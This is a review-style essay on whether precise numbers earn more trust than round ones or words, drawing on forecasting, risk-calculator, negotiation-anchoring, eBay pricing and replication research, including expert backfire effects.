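A forecaster can call an event "unlikely", or give it a 40 percent or a 37 percent chance. Choosing between a word and a number is different from choosing between 40 and 37, and evidence about one does not settle the other. Two of the best-known studies of how people respond to forecasts, one on national security and one on investment, compare words with numbers.

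*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test concerns about giving decision makers numerical probabilities. Decision makers who received them were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. This is the reverse of what we would expect if numbers gave decision makers an illusion of rigor, which is one defense of national security analysts' common practice of giving vague assessments of probability.

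When the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, expressing them as numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worse at the task. Friedman and colleagues think training might correct this. So the experiments give some reason to worry about how numbers affect analysts, but little reason to think numbers make decision makers reckless.

These results are about decisions, which are an imperfect guide to trust. Someone could find an analyst more credible for giving numbers and still want more information, perhaps because a 30 percent chance of failure is harder to ignore than "some risk".

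In the first experiment of *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Robert Collins and David Mandel asked 258 Americans and Canadians to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a fictional company's stock. The adviser said the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, had "about a 20% chance" of doing so, was "likely" to, or had "about a 70% chance". Participants imagined following the forecast, learned whether the stock had gone up or down, and rated the adviser. Collins and Mandel combined the ratings for accuracy, credit or blame, and future trust into one measure of credibility.

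| Forecast | What the stock did | Which adviser was more credible? |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or "about a 20% chance" | rose | the one who gave a number (0.96 standard deviations) |
| "Unlikely" or "about a 20% chance" | fell | the one who used a word (0.80 standard deviations) |
| "Likely" or "about a 70% chance" | rose or fell | no significant difference |

The adviser who gave a number did not come out ahead in every row, so greater trust in numbers cannot by itself explain the pattern. Collins and Mandel explain it by the advice each phrase seems to imply. "Unlikely" draws attention to the stock not rising, so a client hears advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" draws attention to a possible rise, so the advice is less clear. The adviser who said "unlikely" therefore seems to have given bad advice if the stock soars and good advice if it falls. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both point toward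 buying, so the wording makes no difference.

The wording also mattered much less than the outcome. Advisers whose forecast matched the outcome averaged 7.0 for credibility, and the others averaged 3.9. This is harsh on the forecasters, because something with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, and a single occurrence is little evidence of whether 20 percent was a good estimate.

Collins and Mandel were following up experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, who had looked mainly at unlikely events that happened anyway. In those experiments too, forecasters who had given a number kept more credibility than those who had said "unlikely". This was true whether they had given a single figure of 20 percent or a range of 10 to 30 percent, so the advantage can't have come only from the exactness of a single figure. Before participants knew the outcome, the format made no significant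 difference to credibility.

That last result is some evidence against the idea that people trust numerical forecasts more before they know the outcome, although Collins and Mandel doubt that participants had much basis for judging a forecaster at that point. In their first experiment, they asked about credibility only after revealing the outcome, so it doesn't show what people would have thought when they heard the forecast. However, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, cites evidence that people find numerical estimates more trustworthy than verbal ones, and suggests that numbers imply measurement or calculation.

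These findings don't show whether people trust an estimate of 37 percent more than one of 40 percent. Both percentages in the investment experiment were round, and the adviser said "about" before each.

### Is 37 percent more credible than 40 percent?

One experiment included both kinds of comparison but mixed them together. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement. A control group saw an advertisement for a phone. The other groups saw one from a scientific association, which said that either "97.5%", "97%", "97 out of 100", "more than 9 out of 10" or "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Everyone then estimated the share of climate scientists who agree and rated their certainty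 from 0 to 100.

People who read "97.5%" estimated 78 percent on average, with a certainty of 68. People who read "an overwhelming majority" estimated 62 percent, with a certainty of 46, which was no higher than the control group's 63 percent and 49. Myers and colleagues ranked the statements by precision, from the words up to "97.5%", and each step up raised the estimate by 5.8 points and certainty by 7.6.

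Part of that increase must come from the difference between words and numbers, because the first statement in the ranking has no number. The statements also make different claims. "More than 9 out of 10" would be true if 91 percent of scientists agreed, so people who read it had less reason to give a high estimate, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of precision from that of size. They measured how certain people were about their own answers, which may or may not reflect trust in the association. And 97 percent is a share of a group that researchers have surveyed, whereas a forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet.

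In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) describe a much larger experiment that varied only the digits in a personal probability. They had 3,422 American adults use a mock online calculator for their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Whatever participants entered, the site gave them a risk of about 2 percent, with zero to three decimal places. The number rose with added decimals in one set of versions (2, 2.1, 2.13, 2.133) and fell in the other (2, 1.9, 1.87, 1.867), so the researchers could separate the effect of extra digits from that of a larger number. The table combines the two sets.

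| Decimal places | Average believability (1 to 6) | Found it highly believable | Recalled it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.35 | 52% | 93% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 45% | 83% |
| 2 | 4.21 | 45% | 70% |
| 3 | 4.19 | 42% | 43% |

Extra digits made the estimate slightly less believable. The difference between no decimals and three was tiny, at about 0.13 standard deviations, but it should have gone the other way if precise percentages generally won more trust. People rated the figures with decimals as no more accurate, precise or scientific than the whole number. When the figure had decimals, people were unsurprisingly worse at remembering it exactly, but they were also a little less likely to remember roughly how large the risk was.

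The participants then used another mock calculator and compared its figure with their first one. Most saw no difference, and 80 percent thought the two were equally believable. More people chose the figure with fewer decimals as the more believable (11 percent against 9), but more chose the figure with more decimals as the more scientific (20 against 11) and the more accurate (17 against 13). Some people evidently associate decimals with science without finding them more believable. This association appeared only when participants had two figures to compare, as a reader of several forecasts would.

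Still, the experiment doesn't fully settle whether people trust an estimate of 37 percent more than one of 40. A risk of 2 percent is already precise for a probability, since someone rounding to the nearest five would have said 0 or 5. Witteman and colleagues therefore tested whether decimals help a figure that is already precise. A forecaster who says 37 instead of 40 is still using whole numbers, which are easier to understand and remember than 2.133. The study also concerned a frightening disease and a small risk, and people may judge the chance of a new law differently.

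There is little evidence on whether people trust precise probabilities more than round ones. The kidney cancer experiment was large and carefully controlled, but it tested decimals, and the climate experiment can't isolate the effect of precision. Some scenes in Beltrama and colleagues' first experiment involved proportions, but the reported averages combine them with durations and counts. None of these studies had people judge one forecaster who said 37 percent and another who said 40 percent. The expectation that the first forecaster would seem better informed is based mostly on research about prices, distances and other quantities that someone could have looked up.

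### Precise figures from machines

Another possible reason decimals did not help the cancer calculator is that no person chose them. A person who gives decimals has chosen them over an easier number, while a website prints as many as its programmer allowed.

This would fit the finding by Zhang and Schwarz (2013) that a precise price has no extra influence when an automated procedure produces it. If the same is true of probabilities, the kidney cancer result may reflect how people react to calculators more than how they react to percentages, and they might react differently to a doctor who said "2.1 percent."

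Both experiments are more than a decade old, and the machines in them only displayed results. A chatbot asked for the chance that a bill will pass can reply in full sentences, give reasons and say "about 40 percent" or "37 percent" as a person would. Users may assume it had a reason for choosing 37 if they treat it as a conversational partner, but may ignore the precision if they think of it as a calculator. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common, because they compared a person with a procedure, and a chatbot has some features of both.

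## Why do precise opening offers get closer counteroffers?

Researchers can use negotiations to measure, in money, how much a precise number influences people. One side names a price, the other makes a counteroffer, and researchers call the gap between the two the adjustment. If a shopkeeper asks $20 for a bracelet and a tourist offers $12, the tourist has adjusted by $8. In most experiments, people adjust less from a precise offer than from a round one, a pattern called the anchor precision effect.

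Psychologists have two main explanations. On the scale account, a precise price makes people think in smaller steps, so they end up closer to it no matter who named it. On the competence account, people stay close to the price because the person who named it seems to know what the item is worth. If the scale account is right, research on prices shows little about whether listeners trust a forecaster who says 37 percent.

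### Adjusting in smaller steps

Janiszewski and Uy set out the scale account in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008). They proposed that people move away from an anchor in mental steps, which are smaller when the anchor is precise. In one scenario, participants saw the suggested retail price of a plasma television and estimated what it had cost the retailer. They adjusted further from $5,000 than from $4,988 or $5,012. Since one precise price is below $5,000 and the other is above it, the difference can't be due to the precise price being higher or lower.

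Suppose people adjust in steps of $100 from a round price and $20 from a precise one. After three steps, they have moved $300 from the round price or $60 from the precise one, a gap of $240. After six steps, the gap has doubled to $480. The scale account therefore predicts that precision should matter more when people have more reason to adjust and so take more steps.

Janiszewski and Uy tested this prediction with 59 participants in their Study 4a. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)*, a critical review of their paper, gives the results. Some participants read that items were priced very close to their actual cost, which encouraged a small adjustment. The others instead read a plain request to estimate the cost. The scores in the table are standardized, so zero is about the average adjustment and negative scores are smaller adjustments.

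| | Round anchor | Precise anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint that the cost was close to the price | −0.23 | −0.76 | 0.53 |
| No hint | 0.98 | −0.04 | 1.02 |

The gap roughly doubled without the hint, as the scale account predicts. The roundness of people's answers also fits this account. *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic does not reduce its effect on counteroffers* (Thorsteinson, 2021) reports that 73 percent of the answers Janiszewski and Uy received after a round anchor were round, compared with 49 percent after a precise anchor just below it and 46 percent after one just above it. This is weaker evidence, since people may copy the precision of a number they have just read without thinking in smaller steps.

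In another of the 2008 experiments, with 45 students, some participants received extra information that made the round anchor more credible. They still adjusted further from it than other participants did from a precise anchor. This is evidence against the idea that precise anchors work only because they seem more credible, although the round anchor may still have seemed less credible than the precise one.

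### Assuming the other side did its homework

Mason and colleagues thought that a precise offer would make a negotiator seem to have researched the price, even though Grice's maxims describe cooperative conversation and people who are haggling expect to be misled. They first tested whether precise offers draw closer counteroffers at all. In Study 1a, 280 people imagined shopping for bangles in Istanbul's Grand Bazaar, where a shopkeeper asked for $19, $20 or $21. Three similar studies followed.

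| Scenario | People | Round offer | Precise offers | Average adjustment from round | Average adjustment from precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying bangles | 280 | $20 | $19 or $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 |
| Buying coffee for a hotel | 257 | $10 | $9 or $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 |
| Buying coffee for a hotel (managers and business students) | 85 | $10.00 | $9.85 or $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 |
| Selling a used textbook | 247 | $20.00 | $19.85 or $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 |

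People adjusted 14 to 26 percent less from precise offers than from round ones. Mason and colleagues point out that in three of the four studies, this held even when the precise offer was less extreme. A seller might therefore do better to open at $49.75 than at $50.

The textbook study also counts against the explanation that precise prices feel smaller than round ones. If they did, buyers would have less reason to haggle over a precise price, but sellers should ask for more when they get a precise offer. The participants in the study were sellers, and they asked for less when the offer was precise.

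Exclusions may have affected the textbook study's result, which was the largest of the four. Mason and colleagues excluded 99 people who could not correctly type in the offer they had received, a task that is easier with $20.00 than with $19.85. Their statistics imply that 108 people remained in the round group and 139 in the two precise groups. If the three groups started out equal, the study lost about 6 percent of the people who received a round offer and 40 percent of those who received a precise one. The people who remained in the precise groups were then probably more attentive than those in the round group, and attentive people may bargain differently. In the bangles study, only 15 of 295 people failed the check, so exclusions are less likely to have affected its result.

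In Study 3, Mason and colleagues measured what people thought of the person making the offer. The 238 participants imagined that a young man had emailed to offer $1,865, $2,000 or $2,135 for their used car. They gave a counteroffer and rated how far they agreed with five statements, for example that he had put considerable energy into researching the car's value and that he had good reasons for his price. People who received a precise offer thought he was better informed, and people who thought he was better informed made counteroffers closer to his offer. When the researchers took these ratings into account, the effect of precision shrank but did not disappear. This result, called partial mediation, suggests that precise offers get closer counteroffers partly because the person making them seems better informed.

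One of the five statements was that the buyer seemed to understand what he could afford. A person can know his budget without knowing anything about cars, so the score measures how carefully the buyer seemed to have prepared as well as how much he seemed to know about the car.

### From counteroffers to final prices

The four scenario studies and Study 3 were hypothetical, so participants never had to defend a counteroffer. In Study 2, 130 pairs of managers, business students and undergraduates negotiated in person over a used Honda Accord. Buyers were told to pay no more than $13,500, and sellers to accept no less than $12,500. The buyer opened in 74 of the pairs. About half of these buyers were told to avoid round prices, and nearly all of that half named a figure exact to the dollar. In the other 56 pairs, the seller opened with a round price, so the fairest comparison leaves those pairs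 out.

Sellers adjusted by $3,197 from a precise opening offer and by $4,235 from a round one, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. The pairs then settled $2,256 above the precise offers and $2,963 above the round ones. Both differences are statistically significant. Judging by the settlements, precision seems to have saved buyers about $700.

Buyers paid nearly the same on average, $12,932 after a precise offer and $13,022 after a round one, and the $90 difference is not statistically significant (p = .34). Buyers who made precise offers had opened higher, at an average of $10,679 compared with $10,055, so they didn't have to raise their offers as much to reach a price the seller would accept. This difference of about $620 in opening offers accounts for most of the $700. The sellers' counteroffers are slightly better evidence. Sellers asked for an average of $13,891 after a precise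 offer and $14,367 after a round one, but that difference isn't significant by the usual standard either (p = .078).

*How and Why Precise Anchors Distinctly Affect Anchor Recipients and Senders*, which covers three later experiments, reports the same tendency, so the higher opening offers are less likely to be an accident of one sample. Precision made a first offer a stronger anchor for the person who received it, but people who had to be precise chose less extreme first offers. A negotiator who decides to name a precise price may therefore lose some of the advantage by opening with a less extreme offer. Mason and colleagues' live negotiations support the claim that people move less from precise offers, but they don't show that precise offers lead to better deals.

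### What mediation analysis can show

Study 3 is the main evidence for the competence account in Mason and colleagues' paper, and it relies on mediation analysis. Researchers first estimate how much a precise offer raises the rating of the person who made it. They then compare people who received the same kind of offer to estimate how much smaller the adjustment is for each extra point of that rating. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that seems to pass through the rating. For example, if a precise offer raises the rating by 2 points, and each point is associated with a $10 smaller adjustment, $20 of the effect passes through the rating. If precision reduces the adjustment by $60 in total, the rating accounts for a third of the effect.

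Researchers check how far such an estimate could be off by chance by recalculating it thousands of times on random resamples of their participants. In Study 3, the 95 percent range was 3.49 to 40.68, presumably in dollars. The ratings therefore seem to account for some of the effect, but that part could be anywhere from a trivial amount to about $40 on a $2,000 car.

The analysis can't establish that the ratings caused the smaller adjustments, a limit it shares with the analysis of quality ratings in Loschelder's experiment on advice. For example, a participant who was keen to sell might have both thought well of the buyer and made a counteroffer close to the buyer's offer.

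A more convincing test changes the suspected cause directly. Zhang and Schwarz came close to this with computer-generated prices. The precision of those prices had no effect, which favors the competence account.

### Comparing the two accounts in one experiment

Mediation analysis can also compare two explanations if researchers measure both. Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016), in *The too-much precision effect*, did this with house prices. They showed 230 people with no background in real estate a listing with floor plans and photographs. The asking price ranged from a round €980,000 to figures exact to the cent, such as €978,781.63. These people were willing to pay more with each extra digit. (Estate agents, who were also tested, reacted differently to the most precise prices.) Ratings of the seller's competence accounted for about half of the increase among people without a real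 estate background, and the measure of mental steps accounted for almost none of it.

That comparison was a little unfair to the scale account because the researchers measured competence with four questions but inferred step size from the number of nonzero digits in people's counteroffers. A buyer might adjust from €978,800 in steps of €100 and still stop at a round €950,000. If the digit count misses much of the variation in step size, the study could have missed a real effect.

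To fix this, *How attribution of competence and scale granularity explain the anchor precision effect* (Frech and colleagues, 2020) introduced a direct measure of step size. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which participants wrote down every step they took from the anchor to their answer. With the better measure, Frech and colleagues found that both competence and step size mediated the effect. Their two experiments included an estimation task as well as a negotiation, so the result is not limited to bargaining. This is the first evidence of mediation by step size, and it suggests that the earlier failure to find any was partly due to poor measurement.

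Thorsteinson's results are harder to explain with either account. In his first study, 292 people imagined being offered a job with a salary of $40,000 or $39,982. Those offered the round salary asked for $46,416 on average, and those offered the precise one asked for $43,800. A third group received the precise offer along with a warning that some companies, possibly including this one, use overly precise offers to discourage applicants from asking for more. On the competence account, the warning should have weakened the effect, because it gave applicants a reason to think the digits meant nothing. But the warned group asked for $43,372, about the same as those who received the precise offer without a warning.

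Neither competence ratings nor the digits in the counteroffers mediated the effect in this study. Thorsteinson notes that all participants had read that the salary was based on an analysis of industry norms, which may have made the employer look informed whether or not the number was precise. He removed that sentence from the second study and described the tactic more fully, and the effect appeared again. The perceived fairness of the offer did mediate the effect, at least for some participants in each of the three studies.

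A questionnaire can easily mix up the fairness of an offer, which is mainly a judgment about the number, with the competence of the person who made it. One of the four statements that Loschelder and colleagues used to measure competence was that the seller "proposed a fair price", so they may have partly measured fairness. An earlier paper on precise opening offers, *€14,875?!* (2013), proposed that precise anchors work because they are more plausible, which is also a judgment about the number. Someone might think $39,982 is reasonable because it looks like the output of a salary formula, without forming any opinion of the interviewer.

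Recent work on anchoring makes the scale account less secure than it was in 2020. The account assumes that anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon. Röseler and colleagues reasoned that, if this is true, people with less time should end up even closer to the anchor. They ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total and found no sign that less time had this effect.

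In the first of these, 180 people estimated the lengths of 30 rivers, and some had only two minutes for the whole list. Estimates were about 1,570 kilometers longer after high anchors than after low ones, but the time limit did not significantly increase this difference. The test had a flaw, since people with the limit answered faster but did not report feeling more rushed. In two of the other studies, the anchors did not reliably influence people, so there was little effect for time pressure to change.

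None of the four studies compared precise and round anchors, so they challenge an assumption behind the scale account but don't test the account itself. Röseler and colleagues also acknowledge that the steps people wrote down in Frech's experiment are strong evidence that people adjust gradually, at least when asked to record their steps. Those steps became smaller as people went on, so multiplying the number of steps by a fixed size is at best an approximation of the total adjustment.

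The competence account has the better experimental support, mainly because of the results with computer-generated prices, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. People may stay near a precise offer because they think the other side is informed, because the number looks fair, because they are thinking in smaller steps, or for a mix of these reasons. Only the first reason would mean they trust the other side's knowledge more.

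### Round prices on eBay

Many people make round offers even when their own money is at stake, which is strange if precise offers are better anchors. Mason and colleagues treated this as a habit that costs negotiators money, but economists have proposed a reason it might be sensible.

*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examines eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer propose a price below the one listed. The data cover 10.5 million listings of collectibles such as coins, stamps and toys, priced from $50 to $550. Sellers who listed at an exact multiple of $100 received offers 8 to 12 percent lower than those who listed at nearby prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. In an earlier version of the study, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, offers on items with round prices also came 6 to 11 days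 sooner.

Backus and colleagues argue that a round price signals that the seller will come down in order to sell quickly. Economists call a message that anyone can send for free and nobody can verify "cheap talk". Buyers would normally have good reason to ignore it, because if sounding firm always got a better price, every seller would do it. But sounding firm also attracts fewer buyers, so it is worthwhile only for sellers who can wait.

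If a round price lowers what a seller receives by 10 percent and makes a sale 20 percent more likely, both figures from the middle of these ranges, expected receipts from a listing rise by roughly 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). That helps a seller who needs to clear out a collection, but one who is happy to keep an unsold coin and list it again may prefer the higher price from a precise listing.

Sellers who listed at round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and when they refused one, they made less aggressive counteroffers. Buyers who took a round price as a sign of flexibility were therefore right on average. Even the most experienced sellers often used round prices, which suggests that doing so wasn't simply a mistake.

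Round prices might also attract low offers because the items are worse. A seller with a chipped vase may not bother to work out an exact price, and buyers can see the chip in the photograph even though economists analyzing the data can't. To check this, Backus and colleagues used items that British sellers had listed in pounds and made visible on the American site. A British buyer saw £100, while an American looking at the same photographs saw a converted price in dollars that was almost never round. At £100, British buyers' offers fell by about £2.21 relative to American buyers' offers. The item's condition can't explain that difference, because both groups saw the same item. Even after conversion to dollars, the difference is somewhat smaller than the $4 to $5 drop at $100 in the main comparison, so item quality may explain part of that drop.

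Prices ending in 99 had almost the same effect as round ones. A price of $99.99 has more digits than one of $97, but shops use prices like $99.99 so routinely that a buyer has no reason to think the seller worked one out for this particular item.

The eBay study suggests another explanation for the bargaining results, which is that people may stay close to a precise offer because it sounds firm. Thorsteinson cites research from 2018 in which people saw sellers with precise prices as less flexible and were less inclined to negotiate with them. Mason and colleagues also warned that precise offers might signal inflexibility, but they asked only about preparation and knowledge in Study 3, so the results can't separate seeming informed from seeming unlikely to budge. A forecaster who says 40 percent isn't selling anything, so listeners can't take the round number as a willingness to come down.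 If firmness explains part of the effect of precise offers, bargaining experiments overstate how much people treat precision as a sign of knowledge, and their results may not fully apply to forecasts.

### How solid is the effect?

The first experiments, Janiszewski and Uy's laboratory studies, were small. Replication Index lists samples of 43, 85, 45, 59 and 149, with only about 14 people per anchor in the smallest. According to the review, the two studies on motivation are particularly suspicious. The one with 149 participants only just reached statistical significance (p = .047), although it had more than twice as many participants as the other. Adding participants until a result becomes significant can produce this pattern and makes false positives more likely, but the review gives no direct evidence that this happened.

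Janiszewski and Uy also analyzed 12,581 home sales and found that houses with precise asking prices sold for more than houses with similar but rounder ones. Backus and colleagues found a similar pattern in Illinois. The samples are large, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but owners who choose precise prices may be more patient or have better houses. Analyses of completed sales also leave out houses that never sold, so they can't show whether the trade-off found on eBay applies to housing.

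A 2015 project repeated 97 psychology studies that had reported significant results, and only 36 percent of the replications succeeded. One of the repeated studies was Study 4a, the experiment with the television, this time with about 120 participants. People again adjusted less from precise anchors than from round ones, but the difference was no larger when they had more reason to adjust. The project counted this as a success. Replication Index calls that a coding mistake, because the original study's main finding was that the difference was larger when people had more reason to adjust.

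The replication is encouraging for the general effect of precision, but it is a setback for the scale account because it didn't find the widening gap, which was that account's most distinctive prediction. The effect was also much smaller in the replication. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistics, the average gap between round and precise anchors was about two standard deviations in the original experiment and just under half of one in the replication.

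FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a single replication, by Chandler, dated 2023. Like the 2015 project, it found that precision and motivation each had an effect but did not interact. FORRT says that Chandler repeated Study 4b, while Replication Index says that the project repeated 4a, but this is probably one experiment listed under two dates, so counting it as two independent confirmations would be a mistake.

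The published record looks almost too consistent. Loschelder and colleagues counted 49 studies of anchor precision that had appeared by March 2016, and all found that more precise anchors had more influence. Even if an effect is real, some studies should fail to detect it by chance. If each study had an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, a common target when researchers choose a sample size, the probability that all 49 would be significant is about 1 in 56,000. If each had a 95 percent chance, the probability is only 8 percent. Some of the 49 may have found an effect in the expected direction that wasn't statistically significant, which would make the record less surprising. More likely, some studies that found no effect were never published, or researchers analyzed their data in ways that favored a positive result.

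Missing studies would make the average effect look larger than it is, but they probably don't account for all of it. The replication found the main effect with a larger sample than the original, Thorsteinson found it three times, and buyers on eBay behaved similarly when spending their own money. We can reasonably expect people without special expertise to make somewhat closer counteroffers to a precise offer. How much closer is uncertain, and the evidence that final prices change is weaker.

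A meta-analysis could estimate the size of the effect and test for missing studies. Researchers announced one in 2019, but it does not seem to have appeared. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 374 effects from 90 studies of opening offers, but precision is not among the main effects it reports. It examines whether negotiators do better by going first and by opening ambitiously. Ambitious offers led to better prices but fewer deals. Petrowsky and colleagues warn that studies often leave out negotiations that end without agreement, which can make an opening tactic look more profitable than it is. Mason and colleagues' analysis of final prices in Study 2 also leaves them out, although only seven pairs failed to reach a deal.

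## When does a precise number fail or backfire?

Almost all of the early experiments on precise offers used people who don't bargain for a living. Testing professionals can help separate the two main explanations. On the scale account, each extra digit makes people think in smaller steps, so it should keep both amateurs and professionals closer to the asking price. On the competence account, professionals may react differently if they have learned that sellers who know the market rarely ask for an amount exact to the cent.

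### How experienced negotiators react

Loschelder and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,320 people, excluding those who guessed what was being studied. In the first, the house-price experiment, 230 amateurs were willing to pay more with each extra digit of precision. The researchers also showed the listing to 223 German estate agents, who averaged 17 years of experience. As the price became more precise, the agents were willing to pay more up to a point and then less, a pattern researchers call an inverted U.

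To test for an inverted U, Loschelder and colleagues compared two equations:

W = a + bx

W = a + bx + cx²

Here W is the most a person would pay, and x is the number of digits the seller specified, from 2 for €980,000 to 8 for €978,781.63. The first equation is a straight line, so each extra digit changes W by b. The second allows a curve. If b is positive and c is negative, W rises until x = −b/(2c) and then falls, because x² grows faster than x.

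A straight line fitted the amateurs' answers well, with each extra digit adding about €29,500. A curve fitted the agents' answers better than a straight line did, with b = 101.3 and c = −10.55 in thousands of euros, which puts the peak at 4.8 digits. The best straight line for the agents was almost flat, which on its own would suggest that they ignored precision. The table gives the amounts calculated from these equations.

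| Asking price | Digits | Amateurs would pay | Estate agents would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €980,000 | 2 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| €978,790 | 5 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| €978,781.63 | 8 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

A curve that rises and then levels off would also produce a negative c, so a negative c doesn't prove that the amount falls. The difference between the agents' and amateurs' curves just missed statistical significance (p = .067). So did the difference between professionals and amateurs in the second experiment (p = .083), where 207 goldsmiths and jewelers and 225 amateurs priced a diamond necklace. The professionals' peak was again at about five digits.

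The other three experiments are better evidence of a fall, because they compared a very precise price directly with a moderately precise one. In the third, estate agents imagined buying a chemical plant for €26,000,000, €25,750,000 or €25,748,637. The most precise price has no cents, so the result can't be due to haggling over cents seeming odd. In the fourth and fifth, some participants also read the other side's reasons for a very precise figure.

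| Average maximum that experts would pay | Round | Moderately precise | Very precise | Very precise, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents buying a chemical plant | €19.64 million | €21.95 million | €19.85 million | – |
| Car salespeople buying a used Peugeot | €22,447 | €23,931 | €20,929 | €23,350 |
| Recruiters setting a starting salary | €41,700 | €43,393 | €42,016 | €43,325 |

Experts were willing to pay less for the very precise figure than for the moderately precise one in all three experiments, although the difference among recruiters was borderline (p = .052). Across the five experiments, ratings of the other side's competence partly explained why the amounts rose with precision for amateurs, and why they rose and then fell for experts. The digits in people's counteroffers did not explain these patterns, but they are a weak measure of mental steps. According to the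 Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?*, Loschelder thinks amateurs assume that someone who names such an exact price must have worked hard on it, while experts find the price too precise and think less of the person.

The effect of giving reasons is stronger evidence for the competence account, because the researchers controlled who received them. The car's seller explained that the price was based on an expert's appraisal, adjusted for dealer inspections, a small scratch and the car's use only for long journeys. Salespeople who read this explanation were willing to pay about €2,400 more than those who saw a very precise price without one.

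These reasons may have made the car seem more valuable as well as making the seller seem competent, because they included an expert's appraisal and a history of long journeys. The recruitment experiment partly deals with this problem, because job candidates also gave reasons for round and moderately precise requests. Giving reasons raised what recruiters would pay by about €1,300 for very precise requests and €700 for round ones, but lowered it by about €800 for moderately precise ones. If the reasons had only made the candidate look more valuable, they should have helped all three kinds of request. However, the gain for very precise requests was not quite significant (p = .063), and neither was the overall difference in how reasons affected the three kinds (p = .079).

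### Which kind of expertise matters

An estate agent who prices a house knows both the housing market and how people bargain. To separate the two, *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* (2019) had 400 estate agents price either a house or a motor yacht in a preregistered experiment. Precision helped up to a point here too, and very precise prices backfired for both the yacht and the house. The agents therefore didn't need special knowledge of an item's value to react against a very precise price, and their general experience of negotiating seems to have been enough.

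The car experiment also supports this, because knowing about cars didn't make people suspicious of the extra digits. The experiment included mechanics, who had worked with cars for nearly as long as the salespeople but negotiated about 5 sales a year, compared with the salespeople's 134. The mechanics reacted like amateurs. On average, they were willing to pay slightly more when the price was very precise (€23,586) than when it was moderately precise (€23,285).

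The professionals seem to share a sense of how people normally state prices. By analogy, the listeners most likely to object to "37.2 percent" may be those who have read many forecasts, whether or not they know much about the bill. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments involved probabilities. Loschelder and colleagues also compared experienced professionals with people who had little or no experience, so their results don't show how much experience it takes for the reaction to change.

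### Prices that put people off negotiating

*Too precise to pursue* (Lee, Loschelder and colleagues, 2018) begins with an anecdote in which one of the researchers suggested that a colleague list his condominium at a precise price. The colleague asked for something like $454,963, which was well within the condominium's market value, and nobody made an offer.

Most experiments on precise offers start once people are already negotiating, so they would miss anyone whom a precise price had discouraged from negotiating at all. In their first study, Lee and colleagues asked 201 business students to choose between two coordinators renting out similar event spaces. The students had time to negotiate with only one. One coordinator asked for $21,947 and the other for $22,000, and just 18 percent of the students chose the cheaper, more precise offer. The students expected the coordinator with the precise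 price to go no lower than about $20,500 and the other to go down to about $19,100.

The round offer was always on the left of the screen, which may have made it more attractive. When the researchers varied the order in a second study, with 440 students, the preference for round prices was much weaker, and 43 percent chose the more precise price. The preference also depended on how precise the other price was. When students compared a round price with one that had three precise digits, such as $350,000 with $349,000, 53 percent chose the precise one. Only 36 percent did when it had six, as in $348,889.

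In two later studies, participants imagined renting an apartment to someone who offered either $2,100 or $2,117.53 a month. In the larger one, with 554 students, 60 percent refused to negotiate with the renter who made the precise offer, compared with 44 percent for the round offer. In the other study, 155 participants could also accept the offer as it stood, and 48 percent rejected the precise offer without negotiating, compared with 29 percent for the round one.

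In the smaller study, ratings of how inflexible the renter seemed accounted for much of the difference in how often people walked away, but ratings of how knowledgeable the renter seemed did not. The inflexibility scale included whether the renter seemed neurotic or unreasonable, so it may partly have measured dislike. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence that people avoid negotiating with someone they think is inflexible. When reviews from previous landlords described a renter as inflexible, 81 percent of participants declined to negotiate, compared with 7 percent when the reviews described the renter as flexible.

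Lee and colleagues then looked at 11,203 homes for sale in six American cities. Sellers who had first listed at more precise prices were more likely to have cut them since, presumably because they attracted too few buyers. The effect was small. In the simplest estimate, one more precise digit in a six-figure price raises the odds of a cut by about 9 percent, which would raise an average home's chance of a cut from 34 to 36 percent. Sellers who choose precise prices may also be quicker to cut them for other reasons.

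The results on inflexibility don't fit the competence account or the scale account particularly well. People still seem to ask why the other side chose such an exact number, as the conversational explanation suggests, but they conclude that the other side won't budge.

Thorsteinson's results seem to contradict this, because precise salary offers sometimes made job applicants more willing to negotiate. In his first study, 49 percent of those offered $39,982 said they would ask for more, compared with 29 percent of those offered $40,000. He found no significant difference in his second study, and in his third the difference appeared only among people he had warned about the tactic. Both his results and Lee and colleagues' may simply mean that people were less happy with the precise offer. Lee and colleagues' participants could look for another seller or renter, so refusing to negotiate usually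 meant walking away, while an applicant who doesn't ask for more is presumably content to take the salary.

### When buyers bid above the asking price

If precise prices work by making sellers seem unwilling to accept less, they should have little effect on buyers who expect to pay more than the asking price. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021) tested precise prices in this situation in *Precision in a Seller’s Market*.

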